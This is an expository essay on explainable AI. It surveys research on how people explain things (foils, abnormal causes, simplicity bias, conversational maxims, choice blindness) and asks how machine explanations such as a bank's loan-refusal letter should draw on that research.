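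4. **Where did the reason come from?** Someone may have read it off the model, found it in a record of how people designed the system, or thought of it afterwards. A reason that someone thought of afterwards may be a good one, but it is not yet evidence about what the model did.
5. **What else would have changed the outcome?** A true and respectable cause may sit beside a decisive one that is harder to defend.

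Suppose the bank writes to the applicant: "Our scoring model, which is correct for 90% of customers, refused your application because of your payment history, in line with our responsible lending policy." The 90% figure describes the whole model and gives her no information about her own case. The statement about her payment history is a causal claim, and it is true. By citing its policy, the bank claims that the refusal was right, which she cannot assess until she has read the policy. The fifth question brings up District D, which the bank did not mention. A different district would have changed the outcome just as surely as a different payment history.

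## How people ask for, choose and give explanations

Anyone who explains a decision has to leave something out. The bank's letter to the applicant, for example, cited her payment history and left out her district. The philosopher Hanson, whom Miller quotes, imagined four people giving different explanations of the same road death, which could all be right. A physician would cite multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defective brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend.

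Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications to find out how people make this choice. He distinguishes causal attribution, working out what caused an event, from explanation, which also involves selecting a few of those causes and conveying them to somebody. In his view, a program that displays a complete chain of causes has done only causal attribution. Most of the experiments he draws on concern people explaining accidents, illnesses and each other's behaviour. Whether machines should copy these habits is a separate question, but the findings do suggest what order to work in when preparing an explanation.

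### Find the foil

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) called the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". One question can have many foils. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "instead of leaving it closed", "instead of opening the window" or "instead of letting Michael do it". "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

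In 1990, Peter Lipton proposed a rule, the Difference Condition, for answering questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" The answer has to name a cause of P that had no counterpart in the events leading up to Q's not happening. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of two men, Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he developed paresis and Jones did not. If both men had syphilis, it was still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

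Suppose the loan applicant has a colleague with the same income, the same two years in the job and one missed payment, who lives outside District D. He scores 9 − 4 + 4 = 9, and the bank approves his loan. She asks, "Why me and not my colleague?" Her missed payment doesn't explain the different decisions, because each of them lost four points for one. The explanation is that she lives in District D, which is the only difference between them.

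The philosopher David Lewis proposed a different rule, which would let the bank give the wrong answer here. He required a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, if the foil had happened. The applicant's missed payment meets this condition because it helped cause her refusal but would not have helped cause a refusal of her colleague, which would have come partly from his own missed payment. Peter Lipton rejects Lewis's rule because of cases like this and requires an actual difference between the two histories.

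The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, classify questions by what the person is comparing. To apply this, suppose the bank approved the applicant a year ago, when she had the same income and address, had been in the job for one year and had missed no payments. Her score then was 9 + 2 − 2 = 9.

| Her question | What she is comparing | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me? | nothing she has stated | the whole calculation |
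| Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? | two outcomes for the same application | anything that cost her the missing point, such as the missed payment or the district |
| Why me and not my colleague? | two applicants | the district |
| Why this year and not last year? | herself at two times | the missed payment |

Between last year and this year, the extra year in the job added two points to her score and the missed payment took off four. Peter Lipton leaves open how an explanation should deal with several differences, particularly when they have opposite effects. In the bank's formula, the missed payment explains the lower score because it is the only change that lowered it. In a neural network, it may be harder to tell which change is responsible, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

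*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes counterfactual questions, which have a hypothetical foil ("Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?"), from bi-factual ones, which compare two things that really happened ("Why did you refuse me but approve my colleague?"). Someone may ask the second kind because they want an answer to the first. Peter Lipton suggests that when we ask why Smith and not Jones fell ill, we often want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well, and we use Jones as a stand-in. The applicant may likewise be using her colleague to ask what would have got her approved. In that case, "your district" correctly answers the question she asked but doesn't tell her something she could use, that with no missed payment she would have scored 11. A careful loan officer would answer the question about the colleague and then check whether she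 wanted to know anything else.

People often don't mention a foil. If we read "Why did you refuse me?" as "Why did you refuse me rather than not refuse me?", a proper answer would have to include every cause, as Peter Lipton showed. Miller suggests asking the person what they expected or, failing that, using the normal case as the foil. A system that diagnoses glaucoma could compare the patient with typical people who don't have it. The bank could compare the applicant with a typical successful applicant, but it would be guessing what puzzles her.

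Researchers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Most of the researchers Miller cites think it does. Van Bouwel and Weber think that merely curious people may want to know how an event came about, from start to finish, while surprised people want a contrast. An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon supports a more modest claim, that contrasts influence which features people mention. They asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The describers mentioned more features overall, while the explainers concentrated on features that distinguished the categories.

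Miller illustrates contrastive explanation with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. In his simplified scheme, spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, while beetles have six legs, two eyes and two wings. If a user asks why the program labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, it can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. If the user asks why it labelled one picture a fly and another a beetle, the number of legs wouldn't explain the difference, because both have six. The program would have to cite the fly's five eyes and the beetle's two.

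The user then asks why the program counted eight legs instead of six, and the program highlights the legs in the picture. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". Finally, the user points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it classifies only arthropods. The user has now asked about the label, the input, the training data and the program's purpose. A ranked list of the most important features, which many explanation tools produce, would have answered only the question about the label.

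### Select the causes

Even when the foil is clear, an event still has many possible causes. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash. When the psychologist Denis Hilton diagrammed its causal chain, he found more than 20 events and 30 causes. People who explain the crash mention one or two of those causes.

People tend to single out the same conditions as "the" cause of an event, though John Stuart Mill thought it capricious to single out any one. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) takes an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, in which a train crashes. It would not have crashed if it had been going more slowly, if it had carried a lighter load, or if one of the rails had not been bent. If trains normally run at that speed with that load, people will say the bent rail caused the crash, because they compare the event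 with the normal case and name what was abnormal.

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, tested this idea in two experiments with short descriptions of events. In one description, Ralph trips up over Linda while dancing. Participants also read that almost everyone else trips over Linda, that Ralph trips over almost everyone else, and that he has almost always tripped over her before. They concluded that something was special about both dancers. In another description, Sally buys something in a supermarket. Almost everyone else buys something there, Sally buys something in almost every other supermarket, and she has almost always bought something in this one. The pattern of information is the same, but participants answered that nothing was special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion.

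Neither description covers what other people do with other partners or in other shops, and Hilton argues that readers fill this in from experience. Ralph and Linda stand out as clumsy because dancers trip only sometimes, while Sally does not stand out because shoppers nearly always buy something. In the first experiment, this background knowledge changed how informative people found each fact. In the second, informativeness ratings predicted which causes people named.

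Someone who explains a decision by citing what was unusual needs to know what the listener regards as normal, and may leave out causes that affect almost everyone. At a branch of the bank where nearly all the customers live in District D, the two-point deduction for living there would be normal. A loan officer who cited only what was unusual about each applicant would mention missed payments and short employment, but never that deduction.

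#### Undoing events in the imagination

In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a story about a car crash to study which events people change when they imagine a different outcome. A Mr Jones drives through a yellow light, and a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car and kills him. In one version, Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined that they were members of his family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They more often imagined a different route if they had read that the route was unusual, and a different departure time if they had read that he left early. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to take the side of the teenager's family instead, they more often changed something the teenager had done, which suggests that they weren't simply choosing the least probable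 event in the story.

Hilton reports later evidence that people tend to judge as causes the conditions they most readily imagine being different, so a person's point of view affects what they call the cause. A loan applicant and a loan officer who both fully understand the formula could still disagree about what caused a refusal, because the applicant imagines the bank using a fairer formula and the officer imagines the applicant paying on time.

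People's views about what is permitted also affect what they call a cause. Samland and Waldmann, in work that Miller describes, told participants about a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, leaving none. Both acts contributed equally, but participants gave the professor's a causal rating more than three times as high. When breaking a rule led to a good outcome, the difference was small. Hilton thinks people in such settings take "cause" to mean "morally or institutionally responsible". If he is right, someone who asks what caused a decision may also be asking whether it was justified, and an explainer should find out which question they mean.

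Responsibility also has a formal measure that ignores such norms. Chockler and Halpern define the responsibility of a cause as

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. The applicant's missed payment and her district both get the maximum of 1, because changing either would have reversed the refusal with nothing else altered. Now take someone with the same figures but only one year in the job, who scores 5. Without the missed payment he would score 9, so its responsibility is still 1. Without the district he would score 7 and still fail. But if he also had a second year in the job, his result would depend on the district (7 with the deduction, 9 without it), so N is 1 and the district's responsibility is ½.

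Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested this measure in a game where teams counted triangles and players then rated each other's responsibility for winning or losing. It predicted the ratings well, and better than a simple test of whether the result would have changed without the player. For the original applicant, though, the measure scores payment and district equally, so choosing which one to mention requires another criterion.

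#### The pull of simplicity

People like explanations with few causes. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman called Cheryl who was tired, nauseous and gaining weight. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had mononucleosis and a stomach virus and had stopped exercising. But perhaps they just thought that pregnancy was more probable than the other three causes together.

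Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, separated simplicity from probability by inventing diseases on an alien planet. An alien has two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases each cause one of them. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

Lombrozo then told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, and 250 and 220 had the other two. If those two occur independently, the expected number of aliens with both is

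750 × (250/750) × (220/750) ≈ 73

so the pair of diseases was about one and a half times as likely as the single one. Even so, 61% chose the single disease. When the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third still did. The students did respond to the numbers, and as the single disease became less likely, fewer of them chose it. As a group, they behaved as if the single disease had started out about four times as likely as the pair and then adjusted for the frequencies roughly as they should have.

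In the next experiment, 108 people watched screens of individual aliens, some with a disease and some without, and later estimated how common each disease was. When a pair of diseases was twice as likely as a single disease to be the right explanation, people who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% for everyone else and a true figure of about 7%. Lombrozo argues that choosing the simple explanation led them to overestimate that disease's frequency, since they estimated the frequency of the other diseases as accurately as everyone else did.

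The preference for a single disease largely disappeared when participants didn't have to do the arithmetic. In the version where about 73 aliens were expected to have both diseases, Lombrozo told some participants that number, and only 17% of them chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one had a weaker effect, with 46% choosing the single disease. An explainer who has to defend a complicated but probable account should therefore say how often the causes occur together instead of leaving the listener to calculate it.

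Later work found that the preference for simple explanations depends on how the causes are related to the effects. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared simple and complex explanations under three causal structures. They strongly preferred simplicity when choosing between one cause and two to explain two independent effects, as on the alien planet. The preference was only modest when the choice was between one cause and two that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed in the third structure. The loan refusal is a single effect that the missed payment and the district produced jointly, so the alien experiments are weak grounds for telling the applicant about only one of them. According to Neuroscience News, the psychologist Vrantsidis, who has studied simplicity with Lombrozo, recommends asking explicitly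 whether several factors might be at work, including unmentioned ones.

#### Causes that drop out

People may leave a cause out of an explanation because they no longer believe in it or because it has become too obvious to mention. Hilton compared two stories to separate these reasons. In the first, a factory worker with lung cancer blames the factory, where the cancer rate is nine times that of comparable industries. Participants then learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, and they became less confident that the factory was the cause. In the second story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. Participants then learned that this was a routine test at a watch factory. They considered "because the hammer hit it" a worse explanation than before, less informative and less relevant, but they believed it just as firmly. The better explanation was a fault in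 the glass, which most watches don't have.

The difference matters to anyone who uses an explanation to fix something. The bank's letter did not mention District D, which might mean that the address had no effect, or only that the writer took the deduction for granted.

### Prefer causes to bare statistics

Miller finds that citing a probability or a statistical pattern is less effective than citing a cause, and that the most probable explanation is not always the best one to give. He sums this up as "probabilities probably don't matter", but says in the same passage that truth and likelihood are important in explanation.

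He imagines a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. "Most students got about 50%" will not satisfy her. It would be better to add why most students did badly, and better still to tell her what went wrong in her own paper. Josephson and Josephson have a neater example, in which someone draws a ball from a bag that contains only red balls and asks, "Why is this ball red?" "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer because it doesn't explain how this ball came to be red; somebody may have painted it. But the same answer is a good one to "Why did we draw a red ball?", since the contents of the bag did determine what we would draw.

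The bank faces both kinds of question. If the applicant asks why she is a bad risk, "People in District D repay less often" is only a statistic about her neighbours and gives no cause that applies to her. If she asks why the formula takes off two points, the same sentence is a reasonable causal answer, because the algorithm set that weight to fit the pattern in past loans. Miller's arthropod program similarly cites its training data as the source of its claim that spiders have eight legs. The rule against statistics therefore needs care with learned models, where a statistical pattern may be the cause of what the person is asking about. She could still reasonably ask why people in the district repay less often, and the bank may not know.

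A less probable cause can be the better explanation. Miller's example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Oxygen in the atmosphere was certainly a cause, while the faulty seals were only a likely one. The seals are still the better explanation, because everyone assumes the oxygen and it is there when shuttles don't explode. Hilton noticed a related trade-off in the *New York Times* reports on the disaster. "Something about the booster rocket" was very likely to be true but of little use. As the newspaper made its explanation more precise, the explanation became more likely to be wrong.

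Lombrozo found that about half of the 144 students cited probability to justify their choice of explanation, and that the probabilities had a considerable effect on what they chose. Probability therefore matters to people when they decide which explanation to believe, even though a probability by itself makes a poor explanation.

### Fit the account to the listener

In 1990, Hilton proposed that explaining is a kind of conversation. The explainer first diagnoses what caused the event, then takes on the social task of closing a particular gap in another person's knowledge. The same diagnosis can lead to different explanations. To explain the Challenger disaster, one would cite the faulty seals to someone interested in the shuttle's design, but the cold weather, which made the rubber seals stiff, to someone asking about the decision to launch that day.

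If explanations are part of a conversation, they should follow its rules. Hilton takes these from the philosopher Paul Grice, who listed four maxims for cooperative speakers:

- *Quality*: say only what you believe and have evidence for. The bank may not blame debts that the formula never considered.
- *Quantity*: give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The applicant already knows that she missed a payment, but not that it cost her four points.
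- *Relation*: be relevant. If she asks about her colleague, the answer has to be about the district.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly. "Your behaviour index was adverse" fails this one, as "O-rings" did for newspaper readers who hadn't heard that this was the name of the seals.

There is experimental evidence that people adapt their explanations to what their listener already knows. In *Attribution in conversational context*, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. They tended to choose a cause that they thought the partner did not know. The researchers had reason to expect this tendency to be stronger in people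 who closely monitor their own social behaviour, but it was no stronger in them and, if anything, was weaker.

Halpern and Pearl turned the same idea into a formal definition. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations she considers possible, and define an explanation as information that rules out enough of them for her to identify the cause. Their definition also allows for a listener who knows the facts but not how they are connected. Most loan applicants, for example, know their own income and address but not the formula that connects them to the decision.

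Irrelevant details can weaken the effect of relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who spent either 3 or 31 hours a week studying. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions, giving the 3-hour David a higher grade and the 31-hour David a lower one than participants without those facts did. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random. They had apparently followed Grice's maxims and assumed that nobody would mention a fact unless it mattered. By the same logic, a bank that lists 30 factors in a refusal letter could weaken the impression made by the two that decided the case.

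Conversations also continue after the first answer. Antaki and Leudar found that most statements in people's explanations supported a claim. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" explains the heat to a listener who has felt the water, but is an argument that the water must be hot to one who hasn't. "The refusal was sound because you missed a payment" can also be either an explanation or an argument, and an applicant who doubts that the refusal was sound will want to argue rather than learn the cause. Walton's rules for explanatory dialogues add a closing stage in which the explainer checks understanding with new questions, because listeners may say "I see" when they don't understand.

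### When the explanation is a reason

Much of this research concerns human actions, which people explain differently from other events. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose account Miller considers the most complete, starts by distinguishing intentional from unintentional behaviour. People call an action intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed the action would bring it about, formed an intention on that basis, was able to perform the action and was aware of performing it.

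Suppose a loan officer approves a customer whom the formula refused. Malle would expect people to explain this in one of three ways. A reason explanation gives the beliefs and desires on which she acted, for instance that she wanted to keep the customer and believed he would repay. A causal history explanation gives the background to those reasons, such as her generous temperament or her training. An enabling factor explanation takes her intention for granted and says what made the action possible, such as a rank that allowed overrides. If she had approved the loan unintentionally, by pressing the wrong key, people would just cite a cause.

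The wording of an explanation can also suggest whether the speaker agrees with the belief behind it. Malle and colleagues point out that "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees about the key, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" does not. Similarly, a bank that writes "We refused you because you are unlikely to repay" endorses its model's prediction. Writing "We refused you because our model predicts that you are unlikely to repay" is more accurate and allows that the model may be wrong.

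Malle's scheme fits some machines well. In a program that plans a rescue robot's route, engineers explicitly represent goals, a model of the surroundings and intermediate steps, which correspond closely to desires, beliefs and intentions. The explanation "It took the north road because it had to deliver first aid and its map showed the south road blocked" describes data structures that determined the route. Miller adds that "it chose this route because it minimises cost" resembles a causal history explanation, since minimising cost is a standing feature of the planner, much like a personality trait.

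The loan formula has no goal, plan or picture of the world, so the suitable explanation is a plain cause, the kind people give for unintentional behaviour. Zerilli describes a network as having "beliefs" in order to predict its outputs, but a network can fit that description without acting for a reason in Malle's sense. The bank's staff did have reasons for deciding to use the formula, and an applicant may well be asking about those. O'Laughlin and Malle found that people tend to explain what a group does together by its intentions, but what unconnected individuals do by background causes. Someone who asks why "the bank" refused her may therefore expect the bank's reasons but be told only how the formula calculated the result.

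People sometimes see intentions where there are none, so their willingness to see them is not evidence that they exist. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having motives, emotions and personalities. Moral judgement also affects whether people see an action as intentional. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says that he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said that he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both stories.

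### Two older theories

Miller warns against two influential accounts of explanation. One is Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's, which holds that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. The full calculation of the applicant's score is an explanation of this type, because the bank's refusal follows from the formula, the threshold and her four figures. But the deduction is the same whether she asks about her colleague or about last year, and it does not identify the fact that answers either question.

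Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people find causes much as a statistician would, by checking what varies with the effect. If John laughs at a comedian, we ask whether other people laugh at him too, whether John laughs at other comedians, and whether John has laughed at this one before. Miller objects that later experiments contradicted the theory. People can identify a cause from a single case, and they explain Ralph's tripping and Sally's shopping differently although the answers to the three questions are the same for both.

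Miller's verdict on Hempel and Oppenheim seems right for everyday explanation, but he is too harsh on Kelley. Hilton, whose own work did much to expose the problems with Kelley's theory, points out that the early experiments gave participants only half the information a statistical analysis would need. When researchers supplied all of it, people's judgements came very close to what the analysis predicts. On his account, the Ralph and Sally cases are not counterexamples, because participants filled in the missing information from experience and then reasoned sensibly.

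Cheng and Novick (1991) defend a version of Kelley's idea in which people look for what varies with the effect within a focal set, meaning the events that the context makes relevant. This is close to Peter Lipton's theory, because the choice of focal set affects the explanation in much the same way as the choice of foil. If the set is all the bank's customers, missed payments and refusals tend to go together, but if it is just the applicant and her colleague, only the address varies with the refusal.

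## Whether machine explanations should follow human ones

Miller surveyed the research on foils, abnormal causes and conversation because he thinks machine explanations should build on it. He made the same case with Howe and Sonenberg in a shorter paper, *Explainable AI* (2017). They borrowed the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers designing it for themselves. They thought explainable AI was going the same way, with researchers building explanations for other researchers.

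### The argument

Step by step, the argument is:

1. Explanations are for people.
2. People bring settled expectations to them, including biases about which causes to mention.
3. The experts who build a model are poor judges of what other people will find useful.
4. Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have studied those expectations for decades.
5. So researchers should build machine explanations on that work, and test them on people.

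Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, judge an explanation by the understanding it produces, which depends on what the audience already knows. For example, a person can use a lamp knowing only that flipping the switch lights the bulb. Knowing that closing the circuit heats the filament would also help them make sense of other circuits, but a listener who had never heard of electric current would not understand that explanation.

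The claim about expectations is less well supported, because most of the experiments concern how people explain human behaviour and everyday events. To extend it to machines, Miller cites de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect them to explain themselves in human terms. This argument is more plausible for a talking robot than for the bank's formula.

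Miller and colleagues report no experiment on whether experts misjudge other people's needs. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites a related study in which domain experts were far too confident that they understood explanation methods they had helped to design.

Miller's premises give good support to his conclusion that human explanation is a good place to start. They don't adequately support his stronger version, that a strong understanding of human explanation is almost essential, because a team that knew none of the literature could still find out what its users need by testing with them.

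### The 2017 scan

To see how much of this researchers were already doing, Miller and colleagues looked at the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked the community to suggest papers, and the list had 23 by May. Miller and colleagues left out one, a psychology survey by Lombrozo, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic.

| Question about the 17 papers | Yes | No | Not scored |
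|---|---|---|---|
| Did it cite research on how people explain? | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Did it build its method on that research? | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Did its evaluation use data on human behaviour? | 4 | 10 | 3 |

These figures come from the paper's table, but in the text, the number of papers that cited such research is four, not five. According to the appendix, the one paper credited with building on the research is a survey, so perhaps none of the 17 introduced a new method based on social science.

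Miller and colleagues describe the scan as only illustrative, but other writers have made it sound more damning than it was. *Explaining Explanations in AI* says in a footnote that none of the papers used social science, and Suh and colleagues say that none included empirical testing.

The appendix also shows that none of the four papers that used human data cited research on how people explain. One of the four introduced LIME, which Miller and colleagues call remarkable work. Its developers learned how people judge explanations by running their own series of experiments. Miller and colleagues argue that many researchers cannot run such experiments, and that existing research is a sound place for them to start. They don't ask for a human study in every paper, and they accept proxy measures, particularly for methods in early development.

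Later counts also found that most papers did not test their methods on people. Suh and colleagues searched a database of abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as untested without reading them, and their list of phrases omitted "user study", a common name for this kind of test. They point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but researchers who read every paper in a sample have found higher shares. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested on users, and a review of 25 papers on reinforcement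 learning (training by reward), in which eight did. The 2017 scan found four in 14. A fifth to a third is more believable than 0.7%, but it still means that most researchers who offer an explanation method have not checked whether it helps people understand.

Some of the existing tests are poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

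### From how people explain to how they should

Research on how people explain things does not show that they do it well. Many of the students in Lombrozo's study preferred an explanation involving one disease to a more likely one involving two. A medical program that copied them would give patients the simpler explanation even when the more complicated one was more likely. Miller and colleagues come close to recommending this. They cite the same preference and suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful if the main goal is to establish trust.

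Still, a designer has to know about a bias to correct for it. Telling participants how often the two diseases occurred together largely removed the preference, but a designer unaware of the preference would have no reason to supply that figure.

Some of the findings also describe what makes an explanation good, not just what people are used to. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her colleague, "you missed a payment" is a bad answer regardless of people's preferences, because he missed one too. It seems best to require that any explanation be true, be relevant and address the right contrast. The preference for simple stories and unusual causes is a fact about readers, which a designer may use or have to work against. For example, at the branch where nearly every customer lives in District D, the bank should mention the deduction even though nobody there would find it unusual.

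### Rewarding persuasion

Testing explanations on people can also go wrong. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as possible within its format, such as a decision tree no more than ten questions deep. A persuasive explanation gives up some faithfulness to suit the user.

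People tend to trust and understand an explanation more easily if it matches what they already believe. If their beliefs about the model are wrong, a less faithful explanation can therefore score higher in a user study. Herman expects publication to make this worse, because journals and conferences publish the methods that score best, other researchers copy them, and the field gradually adapts to its users' biases without anyone intending to mislead.

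Herman's preferred remedy has two steps. Researchers first produce the most faithful explanation they can in a readable format and check it against the model without involving users. Only then do they shorten or adapt it for people. For example, a team might fit a decision tree 40 questions deep, then cut it to ten, and would know how much faithfulness the shorter tree had lost.

The alternative is to put the user's beliefs into the calculation openly, by adding this penalty to the usual measure of how far an explanation departs from the model:

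C × sum over cases of (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

C runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose an applicant from District D believes that her address has no effect, when it lowers her score by 2 points. With C at 0, the best explanation reports a deduction of 2. With C at 0.5, the total penalty for reporting a deduction of d points is (2 − d)² + 0.5 × d², which is smallest when d is about 1.33. The explanation would then be false, but anyone could see how far the designer had distorted it. Herman concedes that any bias the designer leaves out of the formula will still have an effect that no one sees, and that finding out what users believe is expensive.

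Herman reports no experiments, so this is a prediction about the field. The prediction is credible because psychologists have found that people can feel they understand an explanation that contains no useful information. It is an objection to only some tests on people, because asking users whether they like an explanation is far more likely to cause the problem than asking them to do a task that requires a true explanation.

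*Explaining Explanations in AI* accepts that explanations should be contrastive, selective and social, but warns that whoever selects the causes can steer the listener. A bank could choose the explanation least likely to provoke a complaint. The paper proposes letting people argue back, which requires the system to keep records they can use to contest a decision. The applicant whose letter mentioned only her missed payment could then ask whether the bank would have approved her at another address. But she has to think of the question, so the bank's choice of what to mention still matters.

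### Mistaken accounts of one's own choices

People are often wrong about why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked passers-by to pick the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it mattered when the researchers suggested it.

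In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Learning a pair such as "ocean–moon" raised the rate of related answers, such as naming Tide as a detergent, from 10% to 20%. People explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their own choices from common ideas about what causes such choices, much as an outsider would.

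The stocking study is weaker evidence than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks later argued that people probably examined the pairs from left to right, and that position affected their choice only by setting the order in which they compared the pairs. If so, "This pair seemed better" might have been a fair report of why they chose it.

Experiments on choice blindness avoid that difficulty, because the researchers know that the reasons are wrong. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of these switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When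 they missed the switch, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. In a later test, 180 supermarket shoppers tasted jams and smelled teas, and noticed no more than a third of the switches.

A machine that explained itself as these people did would produce fluent accounts unconnected with its decisions. Miller's advice does not require this, because he separates finding the causes of an event from choosing which to mention and how. A bank can find the causes of a refusal from its formula, then follow human practice in choosing which to tell the applicant. The separation fails when developers train a system to imitate explanations people wrote, as in the game-playing program Lipton described, because the system learns how people find reasons as well as how they express them.

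### What engineers and auditors need

Miller's survey covers only everyday explanations of particular decisions, but some people want other things from a model. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) attributes the disagreement over what "explainable" means to the different aims of several communities.

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2018, reposted February 2026), Sheh and Monteath classify explanations along three dimensions as a way to specify what each group needs.

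- **Source.** An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from somewhere else, such as a second program that watches the first one's outputs.
- **Depth.** An attribute explanation describes how the system used the facts of the case. A model explanation also describes how training led it to use them that way.
- **Scope.** A "justification" covers particular decisions, while a "teaching" explanation covers the system's behaviour more generally. This is yet another use of "justification", and it implies nothing about whether the decision was right.

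Suppose a military robot mistakes a turtle for a weapon. An attribute explanation might highlight the part of the picture that misled it. The people responsible would also want a model explanation, because knowing what went wrong in training may help them predict where the robot will repeat the mistake.

Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. Investigators and regulators need that explanation, and they may also need the least help with presentation because they are determined to understand the system. Sheh and Monteath think an ordinary user who asks a service robot about a surprising action may be better off with an explanation that is easy to accept than with a true one, as long as the explanation fits what the user is likely to see the robot do.

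Sheh and Monteath are right about engineers and auditors, whose needs limit where Miller's advice applies but don't refute it. They concede too much to the designer about ordinary users, however. They say that users may be unable to tell a true account from a rationalisation, so a user cannot know when the robot's explanation will stop fitting its behaviour. The loan applicant is an ordinary user too, and a plausible but false letter could lead her to fix the wrong thing.

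### Evidence instead of recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) revises part of his earlier advice. He argues that giving people a recommendation and the reasons for it often does not improve their decisions. Some people ignore good recommendations, others follow bad ones (over-reliance), and many pay little attention to the explanation in either case.

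Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is poor evidence that Prudence would help them more, because Miller also cites experiments in which the designs that best reduced over-reliance were the ones participants liked least.

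Most explanation tools resemble Bluster, including those that give contrastive explanations. A tool that answers "Why A rather than B?" gives evidence for A, its own recommendation, and against B. It leaves out evidence against A or for B. Miller proposes replacing this approach with evaluative AI, in which the tool may narrow down the options, but the person chooses which to examine and the tool then supplies evidence for and against them.

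His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible conditions as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way before deciding.

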